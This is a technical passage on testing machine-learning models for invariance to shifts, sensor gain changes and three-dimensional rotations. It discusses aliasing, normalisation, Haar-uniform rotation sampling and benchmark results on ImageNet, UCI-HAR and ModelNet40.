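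Models that are invariant to whole-pixel shifts can fail here because of aliasing, which makes fast variation look like slow variation. The signal $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ averages zero. Keeping every second value gives $(1, 1)$, or $(-1, -1)$ after a shift of one step, so the average depends on where the sampling starts. Blurring before downsampling removes this fast variation, but nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, then create more. Alias-free networks therefore resample the signal more finely before each nonlinear step, filter out the fastest variation afterwards, and return to the original sampling rate.

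Michaeli and colleagues compared the alias-free approach with adaptive sampling on ImageNet, using ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Adaptive sampling gave 99.998% consistency for whole-pixel circular shifts but 93.2% for half-pixel shifts, hardly better than the unmodified network's 92.0%. They also measured worst-shift accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every shift in a set. For shifts by fractions of a pixel, adaptive sampling scored 76.31%, below the unmodified network's 77.82%. The alias-free network scored 81.04% on every set of shifts, the same as its accuracy on unshifted images, which was about a point lower than the unmodified network's.

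In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extended the approach to transformers. Ordinary attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches, is not equivariant to fractional shifts, so they used a variant that is. They compared three versions of the XCiT transformer, in two sizes, again on ImageNet with circular shifts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst-shift accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-shift accuracy, half-pixel |
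|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, original | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Small, original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

With whole-pixel shifts alone, adaptive sampling looks like the better method, because its consistency is perfect. Half-pixel shifts reverse the order. The nano model with adaptive sampling loses 5.5 points of worst-shift accuracy between the two sets of shifts, and the alias-free one loses 0.4. (The original models do slightly better on half-pixel shifts because that set reaches only three pixels in each direction, against six for the whole-pixel set.)

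Even the half-pixel test is an easy one for adaptive sampling. Any two half-pixel shifts differ by a whole-pixel shift, to which the method is invariant, so the test's many shifts produce only a few different outputs. Michaeli and Soudry expect the method's accuracy to fall further under shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel, as it did in the 2023 comparison.

The alias-free transformer isn't exactly invariant either. Exact invariance would require replacing the usual nonlinear step with polynomials, which cut accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8% in the nano model. Training is also slow, taking 487 hours on eight graphics cards for the small alias-free model, compared with 69 for the original.

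Maruyama's features have a similar gap, since they are exactly invariant only to shifts by whole readings. A fractional circular shift, like a whole one, multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a factor of magnitude 1, so it leaves the coefficients' magnitudes unchanged. But the features start from the length of each three-number reading, and computing a length is a nonlinear operation that can create frequencies too high for the sampling rate to represent. Maruyama's tests use only whole-reading shifts, so they could not have revealed any loss of invariance under fractional ones.

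### Alias-free models under realistic shifts

All the shifts in the last table are circular. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tests a more realistic shift by taking a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image and moving the crop by one pixel. One column of pixels disappears and a new one enters, much as when a camera turns slightly.

Shifman and Weiss ran this test on the alias-free ConvNeXt and on ordinary networks. In one measure, they used a network's representation of an image to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the picture found. For the alias-free network, the result stayed the same for 89.8% of images, so the circular guarantee failed on about one image in ten. The result stayed the same for 59.2% of images with an ordinary ConvNeXt of similar size, and for 62.4% with DINOv2, a much more heavily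 trained transformer. When they checked the predicted label instead, the alias-free network was stable on 97.3% of images and the ordinary ConvNeXt on 89.8%.

Michaeli and Soudry also tested their small transformer on moving crops, with shifts of up to six pixels, and on fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation, which estimates a value between pixels from the nearest pixels. This model's worst-shift accuracy under both kinds of shift was higher than that of the original, the adaptive-sampling version and three other transformers.

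A circular guarantee can come with a substantial gain under realistic shifts, as it did here, or with very little, as it did for Swin-T on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that filtering makes a network's output change gradually, while adaptive methods select between alternatives, and a small change at the border can change which one they select. The circular scores were all close to 100%, so they could not have been used to distinguish these cases.

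Some robustness to realistic shifts can be guaranteed. Shifman and Weiss score every smaller crop inside an image by a fixed rule and give the classifier only the crop with the highest score. Two slightly shifted versions of an image usually share that crop. If the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere, then with 150-pixel crops from 256-pixel images, at least 93% of images keep the same prediction under every one-pixel shift. The guarantee weakens as the shift grows, because larger shifts leave fewer crops in common.

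### Cutting shifted windows from a continuous recording

For sensor data, a sliding-window test needs readings from beyond the edges of each window. The later version of UCI-HAR includes the full raw signals, but an evaluator would have to filter them the same way as the original data. The original windows may also be enough, because neighbouring windows share 64 readings. Two neighbours together supply 192 consecutive readings, so the first window can slide forward by up to 64 readings. An evaluator can confirm that two windows are neighbours by checking that the second half of one equals the first half of the other.

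The test then goes as follows:

1. For a window that starts at reading $s$, draw a shift $\Delta$, say between −18 and 18.
2. Cut out readings $s+\Delta$ to $s+\Delta+127$ from every channel.
3. Discard the new window if it runs into a different activity.
4. Repeat any normalisation that uses the window's own readings.
5. Apply a circular shift of the same $\Delta$ to the original window, and score the model on both versions.

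The difference between the two scores in step 5 measures the effect of wraparound. For fractional shifts, the evaluator can interpolate the continuous signal before cutting out the window, which avoids joining its two ends.

Step 2 moves all channels together because their relative timing can carry information. *Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification with Minimum Description Length* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, before training a classifier, how much a dataset depends on that timing. One of its two synthetic datasets has labels that depend on synchronisation between channels, while in the other, shifting a channel does not matter. Like step 2, Maruyama's network study applies one shift to all channels.

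Maruyama's models, however, are invariant to more than this. The full feature set takes Fourier magnitudes for each sensor separately, so shifting the accelerometer by 5 readings and the gyroscope by 12 would change none of the features. CatEquiv has the same property, because it combines the two sensors only by averaging and then averages over time. If two activities differed only in the relative timing of the sensors, neither model could distinguish them, and a test that shifts every channel together cannot reveal this weakness.

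Step 4 matters because normalisation depends on the whole window. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier at CERN that helps operators find the angle at which a crystal deflects stray particles. The classifier reads radiation signals while the crystal turns, and normalises each window by its own mean and spread. Fink and colleagues found that perturbing the normalised data directly can produce inputs that no real signal could yield, so they perturbed the raw signal and reran the normalisation.

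On UCI-HAR, a sliding-window test might hardly change accuracy, even for a model with no built-in invariance. Anguita and colleagues cut their windows at regular intervals regardless of the wearer's stride, so the training and test windows already start at many different points in the stride. Moving every start by a few readings gives more windows of the same kind. Photographs are different, since photographers tend to centre their subjects. If accuracy barely changed under sliding shifts but fell sharply under circular ones, the likely cause would be the artificial jump that circular shifts introduce. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for Maruyama's models.

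The evaluator should also report consistency, since accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change. Fink and colleagues judge whole sequences of windows, in which each window drops the oldest reading and adds a new one. They require a reading that appears in several windows to have the same perturbed value in all of them. Under this rule, they found wrong classifications that persisted across neighbouring windows. These runs are more serious than scattered errors, because an operator or a program that smooths predictions over time could dismiss a single odd window but not a long series.

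### When a circular shift is close enough

By the earlier inequality, circular and sliding shifts nearly agree when the readings that enter the window resemble the ones that leave. This happens when a person is sitting, standing or lying still, because the readings barely change. It also happens when a movement repeats and the window holds a whole number of repetitions. If a walker's full cycle of two steps takes 1.28 seconds, a 2.56-second window holds exactly two cycles, and each new reading is close to the one it replaces. At 1.024 seconds per cycle, the window holds two and a half cycles, and a circular shift joins the middle of one cycle to the start of another. Because people walk at different rates, the approximation will be good for some and poor for others when the window length is fixed.

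Michaeli and colleagues give similar examples for images. If an object lies on a uniform background, as in some medical scans, moving the object looks the same as shifting the whole image circularly. For a panoramic camera, a horizontal circular shift is equivalent to turning the camera.

Circular shifts are also a good way to check a model's code. A model designed to be exactly invariant to them should return the same output for all 128 shifts of a window, up to rounding error, and any larger difference points to a mistake in the code. This check doesn't require labels or a trained model.

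## Per-sensor gain changes

A change of gain alters every reading, whereas a circular shift misrepresents real use only at the ends of a window. Maruyama's tests apply separate gains to the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which also changes the balance between them. If the accelerometer's gain is 1.4 and the gyroscope's is 0.7, the accelerometer's readings double relative to the gyroscope's. Dividing all six channels by the same number can't undo that, so a gain-invariant model has to normalise each sensor separately.

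### Dividing by energy

For a window of $T$ readings, the average energy of sensor $s$ is

$$R_s(x) = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{3} x_{s,i}(t)^2,$$

and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the signal. A gain of $\lambda$ multiplies every square by $\lambda^2$, so it multiplies the RMS by $\lambda$, and

$$\frac{\lambda x_s}{\sqrt{R_s(\lambda x)}} = \frac{x_s}{\sqrt{R_s(x)}}.$$

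For example, the one-axis window $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ has an RMS of 2, and dividing by it gives $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. A gain of 1.4 changes the readings to $\pm 2.8$ and the RMS to 2.8, so the normalized window is the same.

The benefit on the matched test was modest, given that gains were off by as much as 40%. In the feature study, Maruyama's orientation-pooling features also keep only frequency strengths, so they are already invariant to circular shifts and rotations. The full set's lead of about five points over them must therefore come mostly from its handling of gain.

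### The floor for quiet windows

Dividing by the RMS fails for a window of zeros and is risky for a nearly silent one, so CatEquiv divides by $\max(\varepsilon, \sqrt{R_s})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed floor. The gain cancels exactly only if the RMS is at least $\varepsilon$ both before and after the change. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a quiet window has an RMS of 0.008, its RMS after normalisation is 0.8. A gain of 0.7 would change this to 0.56, and a gain of 1.4 would change it to 1.

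Whether this matters depends on the floor $\varepsilon$, for which Maruyama gives no value. An accelerometer that measures gravity stays far above any sensible floor, because it reads about 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) even at rest. A motionless gyroscope outputs almost nothing but noise. Capuano, Xu and Estrada Benavides (2023), in *Smartphone MEMS Accelerometer and Gyroscope Measurement Errors*, recorded five stationary phones for four hours each and found gyroscope noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 to 0.0027 radians per second. A floor of one millionth would never take effect on such data, and the normalisation would enlarge the noise of a motionless gyroscope to the same size as the signal from a walk. A higher floor prevents this, but the normalisation then fails to remove some of the gain.

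CatEquiv has a second safeguard against gain changes. Between its two stages, a rescaling step subtracts each sensor's average and divides by its spread. The filter outputs and lengths before this step scale with the input, so the step cancels nearly all of any gain that reaches it. When Maruyama removed the RMS normalisation together with the logarithms of the RMS, macro-F1 fell by 0.05. Most of the network was still nearly gain-invariant because the rescaling step remained, so the loss may come mainly from the missing amplitude information. Removing the normalisation and the logarithms separately would show whether it does.

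### Amplitude features let gain back in

Normalisation discards the overall strength of the movement, which can be useful information. *Autocalibration of accelerometer data for free-living physical activity assessment using local gravity* (van Hees, Fang and colleagues, 2014) identifies rest in wrist recordings by finding ten-second stretches in which each axis has a standard deviation below 0.013 g. Sensor noise alone was about 0.010 g. Because this rule depends on amplitude, multiplying the recording by 1.4 would raise the noise to 0.014 g, and the rule would no longer detect rest.

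In CatEquiv, a gain of $\lambda$ adds $\log\lambda$ to an amplitude feature, and the classifier multiplies this shift by the feature's weight for each class. With an illustrative weight of 3, a gain of 1.4 raises a class score by $3 \times 0.336 \approx 1.0$. If a rival class has a weight of 0, the odds between the two classes change by a factor of $1.4^3 \approx 2.7$, which is enough to raise a 40% chance to 65%. If both classes have the same weight, the odds between them don't change.

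In the feature study, the amplitudes can be used without taking their logarithms. A gain of 1.4 then raises an amplitude by 40%, so it adds more to the amplitude of a vigorous movement than to that of a gentle one.

In the logarithmic version, the difference between any two class scores is a linear function of the two log gains, as long as the floor is inactive. Its smallest value over a rectangle of log gains therefore occurs at a corner, so an evaluator can test just four combinations, with each sensor's gain at 0.7 or 1.4. If the predicted class for a window is the same at all four, no gains in the range can change it, which random draws can't guarantee.

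How well amplitude distinguishes movement from rest also depends on whether the signal includes gravity. Suppose walking adds body acceleration of typically 0.3 g. With gravity, the total is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.04$ g, compared with 1 g at rest. The logarithms of these amplitudes differ by 0.04, about an eighth of the change that a gain of 1.4 produces. Without gravity, the signal at rest is roughly 0.01 g of noise, and the logarithms differ by 3.4, ten times the effect of the gain. CatEquiv's accelerometer signal appears to include gravity, since Maruyama attributes its errors on postures to the loss of gravity's direction. If so, its gyroscope amplitude is probably a much better sign of movement than its accelerometer amplitude.

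### Measured differences between devices

Maruyama describes gains from 0.7 to 1.4 as calibration drift but cites no measurements to support that range. Because the test draws gains uniformly, 71% of them differ from 1 by more than 10%. In 92% of windows, at least one of the two sensors has a gain that far from 1.

Real gain errors seem to be much smaller. Son and Choi (2025), in *Bias Normalization for Sensors in Smart Devices*, compiled manufacturers' datasheets and laboratory results for phone sensors. Their figures imply an accelerometer gain error of about 0.5%. They warn that errors can be 5 to 20 times larger in use than in the laboratory, which would mean 2.5% to 10%. Capuano and colleagues also give 10% as the upper end for uncalibrated consumer sensors.

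Van Hees and colleagues estimated gains from 1,552 wrist recordings made in Britain, Kuwait, Cameroon and Brazil. The magnitude of an accelerometer's reading at rest should be 1 g in every orientation, so they chose the offset and gain for each axis that brought the resting readings closest to 1 g. The average gain correction for each axis and country was between 0.990 and 1.005, with standard deviations of at most 0.014. Even a device five standard deviations below the lowest average would need a correction of about 0.92. The manufacturer had calibrated these research devices, so ordinary phones may well need larger corrections. *The Utility of Calibrating Wearable Sensors before Quantifying Infant Leg Movements* reports gains near 1 for three kinds of wearable sensor after offsets were corrected.

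Stisen and colleagues (2015), in *Smart Devices are Different*, studied 36 everyday phones and watches, covering 13 models, and found that differences between the devices significantly impaired activity recognition. Gain is only one of these differences. *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022), summarising that study, also lists precision, resolution, offset and unstable sampling rates. Grammenos, Mascolo and Crowcroft (2018), in *You are Sensing, but are you Biased?*, plotted resting readings from four of the devices. All lay between about 9.0 and 10.8 m/s², where gravity should give 9.81. A gain of 1.4 would give 13.7 and a gain of 0.7 would give 6.9, both outside that range.

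Gyroscope gains are harder to check, because a motionless gyroscope should read zero whatever its gain. Capuano and colleagues had to use a robotic arm to turn each phone at known speeds. The wide range is therefore a little easier to defend for the gyroscope, but none of these measurements supports errors of 30% or 40% for either sensor.

Differences in how vigorously people move don't justify the range of gains when the signal includes gravity. A gain scales the whole signal, but a brisker walk increases only the body's acceleration and leaves gravity at 1 g.

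The earlier *ColloSSL* (2022) simulated a narrower spread of gains, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1, and added a random offset. It also drew one gain for each device, whereas Maruyama draws new gains for every window. A real sensor's gain stays roughly constant from one window to the next, so a badly calibrated phone would make similar errors all day. Drawing new gains for every window averages over good and bad calibrations, so the resulting score can't measure how much accuracy varies from phone to phone.

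### Faults that multiplication leaves out

The most important of the other faults is probably offset, a constant added to every reading. Van Hees and colleagues tested corrections on 20 of the Brazilian recordings, whose average error at rest was 0.065 g. Correcting only the gains reduced the error to 0.052 g, correcting only the offsets reduced it to 0.012 g, and correcting both reduced it to 0.008 g.

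Dividing by the RMS does not remove an offset. Adding 1 to each value in the window $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ gives $(3, -1, 3, -1)$, which has an RMS of 2.24 and normalises to about $(1.34, -0.45, 1.34, -0.45)$ instead of $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Offsets also interfere with rotation invariance. Suppose an axis has an offset of 0.1 g, about the average for one axis in the Brazilian recordings. It reads 1.1 g when it points up and −0.9 g when it points down, so the length of the reading changes when the phone turns over. Grammenos and colleagues saw this kind of change, which no single gain could produce, in their four devices.

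Subtracting the window's average would remove the offset. Son and Choi used this kind of subtraction in a system that locates a phone indoors from magnetic readings. For one iPhone model, the average error fell from 18.21 metres to less than 0.68 metres. Subtracting the average from accelerometer readings would also remove gravity, and with it most of the information about posture.

Other faults arise because a matched test multiplies readings that the sensor has already recorded. The wrist devices in the study by van Hees and colleagues measure up to 8 g in steps of 0.0039 g. Multiplying a recorded 7 g by 1.4 gives 9.8 g, which these devices cannot output. A device with this gain would record 8 g, flattening the peak (clipping), and no later division could restore it. Rounding to fixed steps (quantisation) causes a similar problem for weak movements. A sensor with too low a gain spreads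 a weak movement over fewer steps, while scaling down a finished recording shrinks the steps along with the signal.

Noise doesn't have to scale with the signal either. If a movement measures 0.03 g with noise of 0.01 g, multiplying the recording by 0.7 reduces both, and the movement is still three times as large as the noise. But if the sensor responds 30% less to movement while its circuits add the same noise, the movement is only 2.1 times as large as the noise. Normalisation restores the movement's size but amplifies the noise by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2.1.

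Even an offset and a gain together may not fully describe a sensor. Of the five gyroscopes that Capuano and colleagues tested, the one with the largest offset at 10 degrees per second had the smallest offset at 40.

### Rescaling and offsets in time-series reasoning

Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Twice Upon a Time*, tested the effects of both gains and offsets on language models that answer questions about time series. One model receives each series as a line plot with its numerical axis. Another receives a "delay map", an image built from overlapping stretches of the series and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Replacing a series $x$ with $ax + b$ leaves this map unchanged for any positive gain $a$ and any offset $b$. A third model receives both images.

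At test time they multiplied each series by 0.1 or 10, or moved it up or down by five standard deviations. They first removed the kinds of question whose answers depend on absolute values or sampling rates, which left 2,020 of the benchmark's 4,125 questions. Without this step, a model could lose points for correctly noticing that a value had changed. Accuracy on the remaining questions was as follows, in percent:

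| Model | Unchanged | × 0.1 | × 10 | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line plot | 52.7 | 58.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Delay map | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 44.1 |
| Both | 66.5 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 65.0 |

The delay-map model was the most stable and the least accurate in every column. The model with both images lost up to 3.6 points under these changes but remained far ahead in accuracy. Ranking the models only by their drop in accuracy would have put the least accurate one first.

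The harm from discarding scale was clearest on a separate test in which models had to give numerical values from single series. The delay-map model scored 29.0%, the line-plot model 78.1% and the combined model 80.5%. Supplying both images, like CatEquiv's use of logarithms, adds back the scale that normalisation removed.

Zisling and colleagues also tried images of how a series' frequencies change over time, with and without normalisation, on a different set of 746 questions. The model with unnormalised images lost 1.9 points when they multiplied the series by 10, but 11.1 points when they shifted it upward. A test of gain alone would have missed this weakness. With normalised images, both losses were 1.1 points. But mild noise, with a hundredth of the signal's power, lowered the normalised version's score by 7.4 points and the unnormalised version's by 0.9.

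## Random three-dimensional rotations

Maruyama's shifts and gains are drawn from limited ranges, but the rotations are drawn from the whole rotation group $SO(3)$. A fair draw should favour no orientation, which means that for every fixed rotation $S$, the product $RS$ should have the same distribution as the random rotation $R$. Only one distribution has this property, and a rotation drawn from it is called Haar-uniform. In a phone test, $S$ could be the way the phone sat on the wearer's belt. After a Haar-uniform rotation, the distribution of the readings doesn't depend on $S$.

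### Drawing a rotation

Nine random numbers don't make a rotation matrix, because its columns must be perpendicular and have length 1. Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, explains a method that starts from random numbers and repairs them. For three-dimensional rotations it goes as follows:

1. Fill a 3 × 3 matrix $Z$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
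2. Factor it as $Z = QT$, where $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length 1 and $T$ has only zeros below its diagonal. (Textbooks call the second factor $R$, hence the name QR decomposition.)
3. Wherever a diagonal entry of $T$ is negative, reverse the sign of the matching column of $Q$.
4. If the determinant of the result is −1, multiply the whole matrix by −1.

Step 1 uses the normal distribution because the probability density of $Z$ then depends only on the sum of its squared entries. A rotation doesn't change that sum, so $Z$ has no preferred direction.

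Step 3 is necessary because the factorisation isn't unique. Suppose the first column of $Z$ is $(3, 0, 4)$, which has length 5. The first column of $Q$ can be $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, with 5 in the top-left corner of $T$, or $(-0.6, 0, -0.8)$, with −5 there. Standard software chooses the sign that limits rounding error, and the usual rule always makes the top-left entry of $Q$ negative. That entry is the cosine of the angle between the first axis and its new direction, so without step 3, $Q$ would always turn the first axis by more than 90 degrees, and the test would never include a slightly tilted phone. Mezzadri demonstrated the bias on 10,000 larger matrices with complex entries. Their eigenvalues should spread evenly around a circle, but they did so only after the correction.

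After step 3, the matrix is equally likely to be a rotation, with determinant 1, or to include a reflection, with determinant −1. Step 4 turns the matrices with determinant −1 into rotations. Maruyama's network study mentions the sign correction but not the determinant. If the study's code left out step 4, about half of its test windows contained mirror-image readings that no turn of the phone could produce.

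An evaluator can avoid these details by using SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, which has a function that returns Haar-uniform rotations with determinant 1. To check any method, an evaluator can draw many rotations and see whether each of the nine matrix entries is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

### Why uniform angles fail

It is tempting to draw three angles instead. Any rotation consists of a turn by $\gamma$ about the third axis, a tilt by $\beta$ about another axis, and a turn by $\alpha$ about the third axis again. These are Euler angles. *The Haar measure in solid mechanics* (2024) gives the Haar-uniform distribution in terms of them:

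$$\frac{1}{8\pi^2}\,\sin\beta \; d\alpha\, d\beta\, d\gamma .$$

The factor $\sin\beta$ makes tilts near 0 or 180 degrees rarer than tilts near 90, just as a band of latitude near a pole covers less of the globe than an equally wide band at the equator. Drawing $\beta$ uniformly ignores this factor and gives a tilt below 10 degrees in 5.6% of draws, when the correct share is $(1 - \cos 10°)/2$, or 0.76%. *Fitting the grain orientation distribution of a polycrystalline material* (2022) describes the remedy, which is to draw $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\cos\beta$ uniformly, with $\cos\beta$ between −1 and 1.

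*On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) makes this mistake. It draws all three angles uniformly from 0 to 360 degrees to cover the space of all rotations, which makes some rotations occur too often. The harm is probably small there, because the training and test rotations come from the same distribution. It could be larger in a matched test. A model trained on upright phones would get about seven times as many windows as it should in which the vertical axis has barely moved, so it would look more robust than it is.

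*Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) warns against another shortcut, drawing a random axis and then a uniform angle of rotation about it, because this produces far too many small rotations. Its alternative is to draw four numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by their overall length, which gives a quaternion, a four-number code for a rotation.

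### Lengths and reflections

Pooled features such as CatEquiv's depend on the fact that a rotation preserves length. Every rotation matrix satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\|Rv\|^2 = v^\top R^\top R\, v = v^\top v = \|v\|^2 .$$

The proof never uses the determinant, so it also covers reflections, such as the one that changes $(3, 4, 12)$ to $(-3, 4, 12)$. Rotations and reflections together form a larger group, O(3), and Maruyama points out that CatEquiv's output is invariant to all of it.

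Carrying a phone differently can rotate it but not reflect it, so SO(3) is the right group for these changes. CatEquiv's additional invariance to reflections discards handedness. Suppose one window has successive readings $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has $(-1,0,0)$ in place of the first reading. No rotation turns one sequence into the other, yet CatEquiv can't distinguish them. This is unlikely to matter for recognizing walking, sitting or lying down, but it could matter for telling left-handed movements from right-handed ones.

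The hand-designed features in Maruyama's other study discard more, because they use only the length of each reading. They would stay the same even if each reading in the window were rotated differently. For example, the accelerometer in a phone at rest might read $(0, 0, 9.8)$ throughout, while the readings from a phone that someone slowly turns over go from $(0, 0, 9.8)$ to $(0, 9.8, 0)$. The lengths are 9.8 in both cases, so only the gyroscope readings can distinguish the two phones. CatEquiv applies its filters before taking lengths. A filter that subtracts the first reading from the last gives 0 for the phone at rest and a vector of length 13.9 for the other.

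### Two sensors in one phone

The accelerometer and the gyroscope can't turn separately inside a phone. When the phone turns, the same $R$ applies to an acceleration $a$ and an angular velocity $\omega$, and their dot product stays the same:

$$(Ra)\cdot(R\omega) = a^\top R^\top R\,\omega = a\cdot\omega .$$

Suppose a phone lies flat on a slowly spinning turntable. Its accelerometer reads $a = (0, 0, 9.8)$ and its gyroscope reads $\omega = (0, 0, 1)$, so their dot product is 9.8. A quarter turn about the first axis changes both readings, to $(0, -9.8, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$, but their dot product is still 9.8. If we turn only the gyroscope's reading, it becomes $(0, -1, 0)$ while $a$ stays the same, and the dot product is 0.

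As long as gravity dominates the acceleration, dividing this dot product by 9.8 gives the rate of turning about the vertical. The original readings correspond to a phone spinning on a table, and the altered ones to a phone tipping over. A model could use this rate to detect, for example, a person turning round on a landing between two flights of stairs, however the person held the phone. But if the test rotates each sensor independently, the dot product becomes a random number between −9.8 and 9.8. The test would then penalise a model for using a valid cue, and might rank it below a model that discards the cue.

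Maruyama's feature study rotates the two sensors independently, whereas the network study does not. The choice makes no difference for the full feature set and CatEquiv, because both take lengths for each sensor separately and are invariant to either kind of rotation. It probably made little difference to the other models in the feature study, since their linear classifiers add features and can't multiply an acceleration by an angular velocity. The plain and circular networks, however, could learn some relation between the sensors, so independent rotations might have put them at a disadvantage.

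Independent rotations are appropriate for sensors on different parts of the body, as in the tests by Baek and colleagues, because a wrist strap can slip while an ankle strap stays in place. Sensors inside one device should still share a rotation. The difference between a model's scores under shared and independent rotations measures how much the model relies on the geometry between its sensors.

### Everyday tilts

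A Haar-uniform rotation is usually a large one. *Automatic indexing of wide-band quasi-Laue neutron diffraction patterns of large unit cells* (2026), a paper on finding the orientation of crystals, gives the probability that its angle is at most $\omega$ (in radians) as

$$\frac{\omega - \sin\omega}{\pi}.$$

Applied to UCI-HAR's 2,947 test windows, the formula gives:

| Angle of rotation | Share of draws | Expected number of windows |
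|---|---|---|
| At most 20° | 0.22% | 7 |
| At most 30° | 0.75% | 22 |
| At most 60° | 5.8% | 170 |
| At most 90° | 18.2% | 535 |
| At most 120° | 39.1% | 1,152 |

Half of all Haar-uniform rotations exceed 132 degrees. If a phone on a belt slips by 20 degrees, gravity changes from $(0, 0, 9.8)$ to about $(0, -3.4, 9.2)$, and an ordinary network may handle this quite well. A Haar-uniform test hardly measures robustness to such small slips, since only about seven windows are rotated by 20 degrees or less.

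Large rotations happen in real use, but often in only a few ways. A flat phone in a tight pocket can have its screen facing in or out and its top pointing up or down, which makes four orientations, each a half turn from the others. A Haar-uniform rotation has only a $4 \times 0.75\% = 3\%$ chance of falling within 30 degrees of any of the four. Sampling from all rotations is a reasonable model of a phone loose in a bag, but for phones in pockets or on belts it can make an orientation-dependent model look much worse than it would be in use.

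Recorded orientations from real wearers would be the best basis for a narrower test. Without them, an evaluator can draw the rotation axis uniformly at random, choose the angle from a stated range, and report a separate score for each range. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly tested point clouds at fixed angles. Maruyama varied the ranges of the shifts and gains but still drew rotations from all of SO(3), so those tests include no result for small tilts.

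Another useful restriction is to rotate only about the vertical axis. Moving an upright phone from the left side of a belt to the front turns it about this axis, which mixes forward and sideways acceleration but leaves the gravity reading unchanged. An evaluator can simulate this turn by rotating both sensors' readings in each window by a random angle about the direction of gravity. This keeps the information about posture that an unrestricted rotation removes.

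### Training and testing on different rotations

Research on three-dimensional objects has long used a similar distinction between vertical-axis and arbitrary rotations. Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs*, compared networks on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. They used the three settings described earlier for point clouds. In the usual shorthand, the training rotations come before the slash and the test rotations after it, and z means rotations about the vertical axis. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

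| Network | z/z | z/SO(3) | SO(3)/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 14.7 | 83.6 |
| PointNet++ | 89.3 | 28.6 | 85.0 |
| MVCNN, 12 views | 89.5 | 70.1 | 77.6 |
| RotationNet, 20 views | 92.4 | 20.2 | 80.0 |
| Spherical network | 88.9 | 78.6 | 86.9 |

PointNet and its successor PointNet++ work directly on point coordinates, while MVCNN and RotationNet classify pictures of an object from several viewpoints. Esteves and colleagues' spherical network sends rays from the object's centre in 64 × 64 directions and records the distance to the surface and the angle at which each ray meets it. Rotating the object moves this pattern of measurements around a sphere. The network's filters are equivariant to that movement, and a final average over the sphere removes its effect.

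The z/z setting measures accuracy when objects stay upright. Invariance to all rotations is unnecessary there, and RotationNet, which lacks it, beats the spherical network by 3.5 points. *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (2019) points out that most ModelNet40 objects share an alignment. Knowing which way is up therefore also helps a model, and random rotation removes that information.

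The z/SO(3) setting shows how much a network's design helps when training didn't include the test rotations. There, the spherical network leads PointNet by 64 points. In SO(3)/SO(3), where both networks train on arbitrary rotations, the lead shrinks to 3.3 points. Augmentation therefore provides most of the benefit here, as it did for body-worn sensors on two of Baek and colleagues' datasets.

The matched test revealed a flaw in how the spherical network implemented its claimed invariance. The network loses 10 points between z/z and z/SO(3), even though its design is equivariant. Esteves and colleagues attributed the loss to the grid of rays, which is denser near the poles than at the equator. A rotation about the vertical keeps every part of an object at the same latitude, so each part has the same resolution throughout training. An arbitrary rotation can move it to a latitude with a different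 resolution. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) later tried a more even grid, which gave better accuracy under arbitrary rotations despite having 3,072 points instead of 4,096.

Esteves and colleagues also measured the flaw directly by comparing the internal features of a rotated object with the rotated features of the original. The average relative error in the last layer was 0.15. A different way of pooling improved equivariance, reducing the error to 0.08, but accuracy under arbitrary rotations fell from 86.9% to 85.8%.

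### Later networks and current practice

An exactly invariant network should score the same in all three settings, because rotating its training data gives it nothing new to learn. Several later designs come close. *Unified Fourier-based Kernel and Nonlinearity Design for Equivariant Networks on Homogeneous Spaces* (2022) lists ClusterNet at 87.1% in every setting and RI-Conv at 86.5%, 86.4% and 86.4%.

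The same table includes networks from *Vector Neurons* (2021), in which each internal value is a three-dimensional vector that rotates with the input. The version based on DGCNN scores 89.5% in both z/z and z/SO(3), and 90.2% in SO(3)/SO(3). Since the design is equivariant, the extra 0.7 points probably come from chance variation between training runs, so differences of that size between invariant networks are weak evidence that one is better.

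Accuracy can stay constant under rotation and still be low. The vector-neuron version of PointNet scores 77.5% in both z/z and z/SO(3), whereas Esteves and colleagues measured 89.2% for the ordinary PointNet in z/z. The vector-neuron version is clearly worse on upright objects, though it is far better on unfamiliar rotations.

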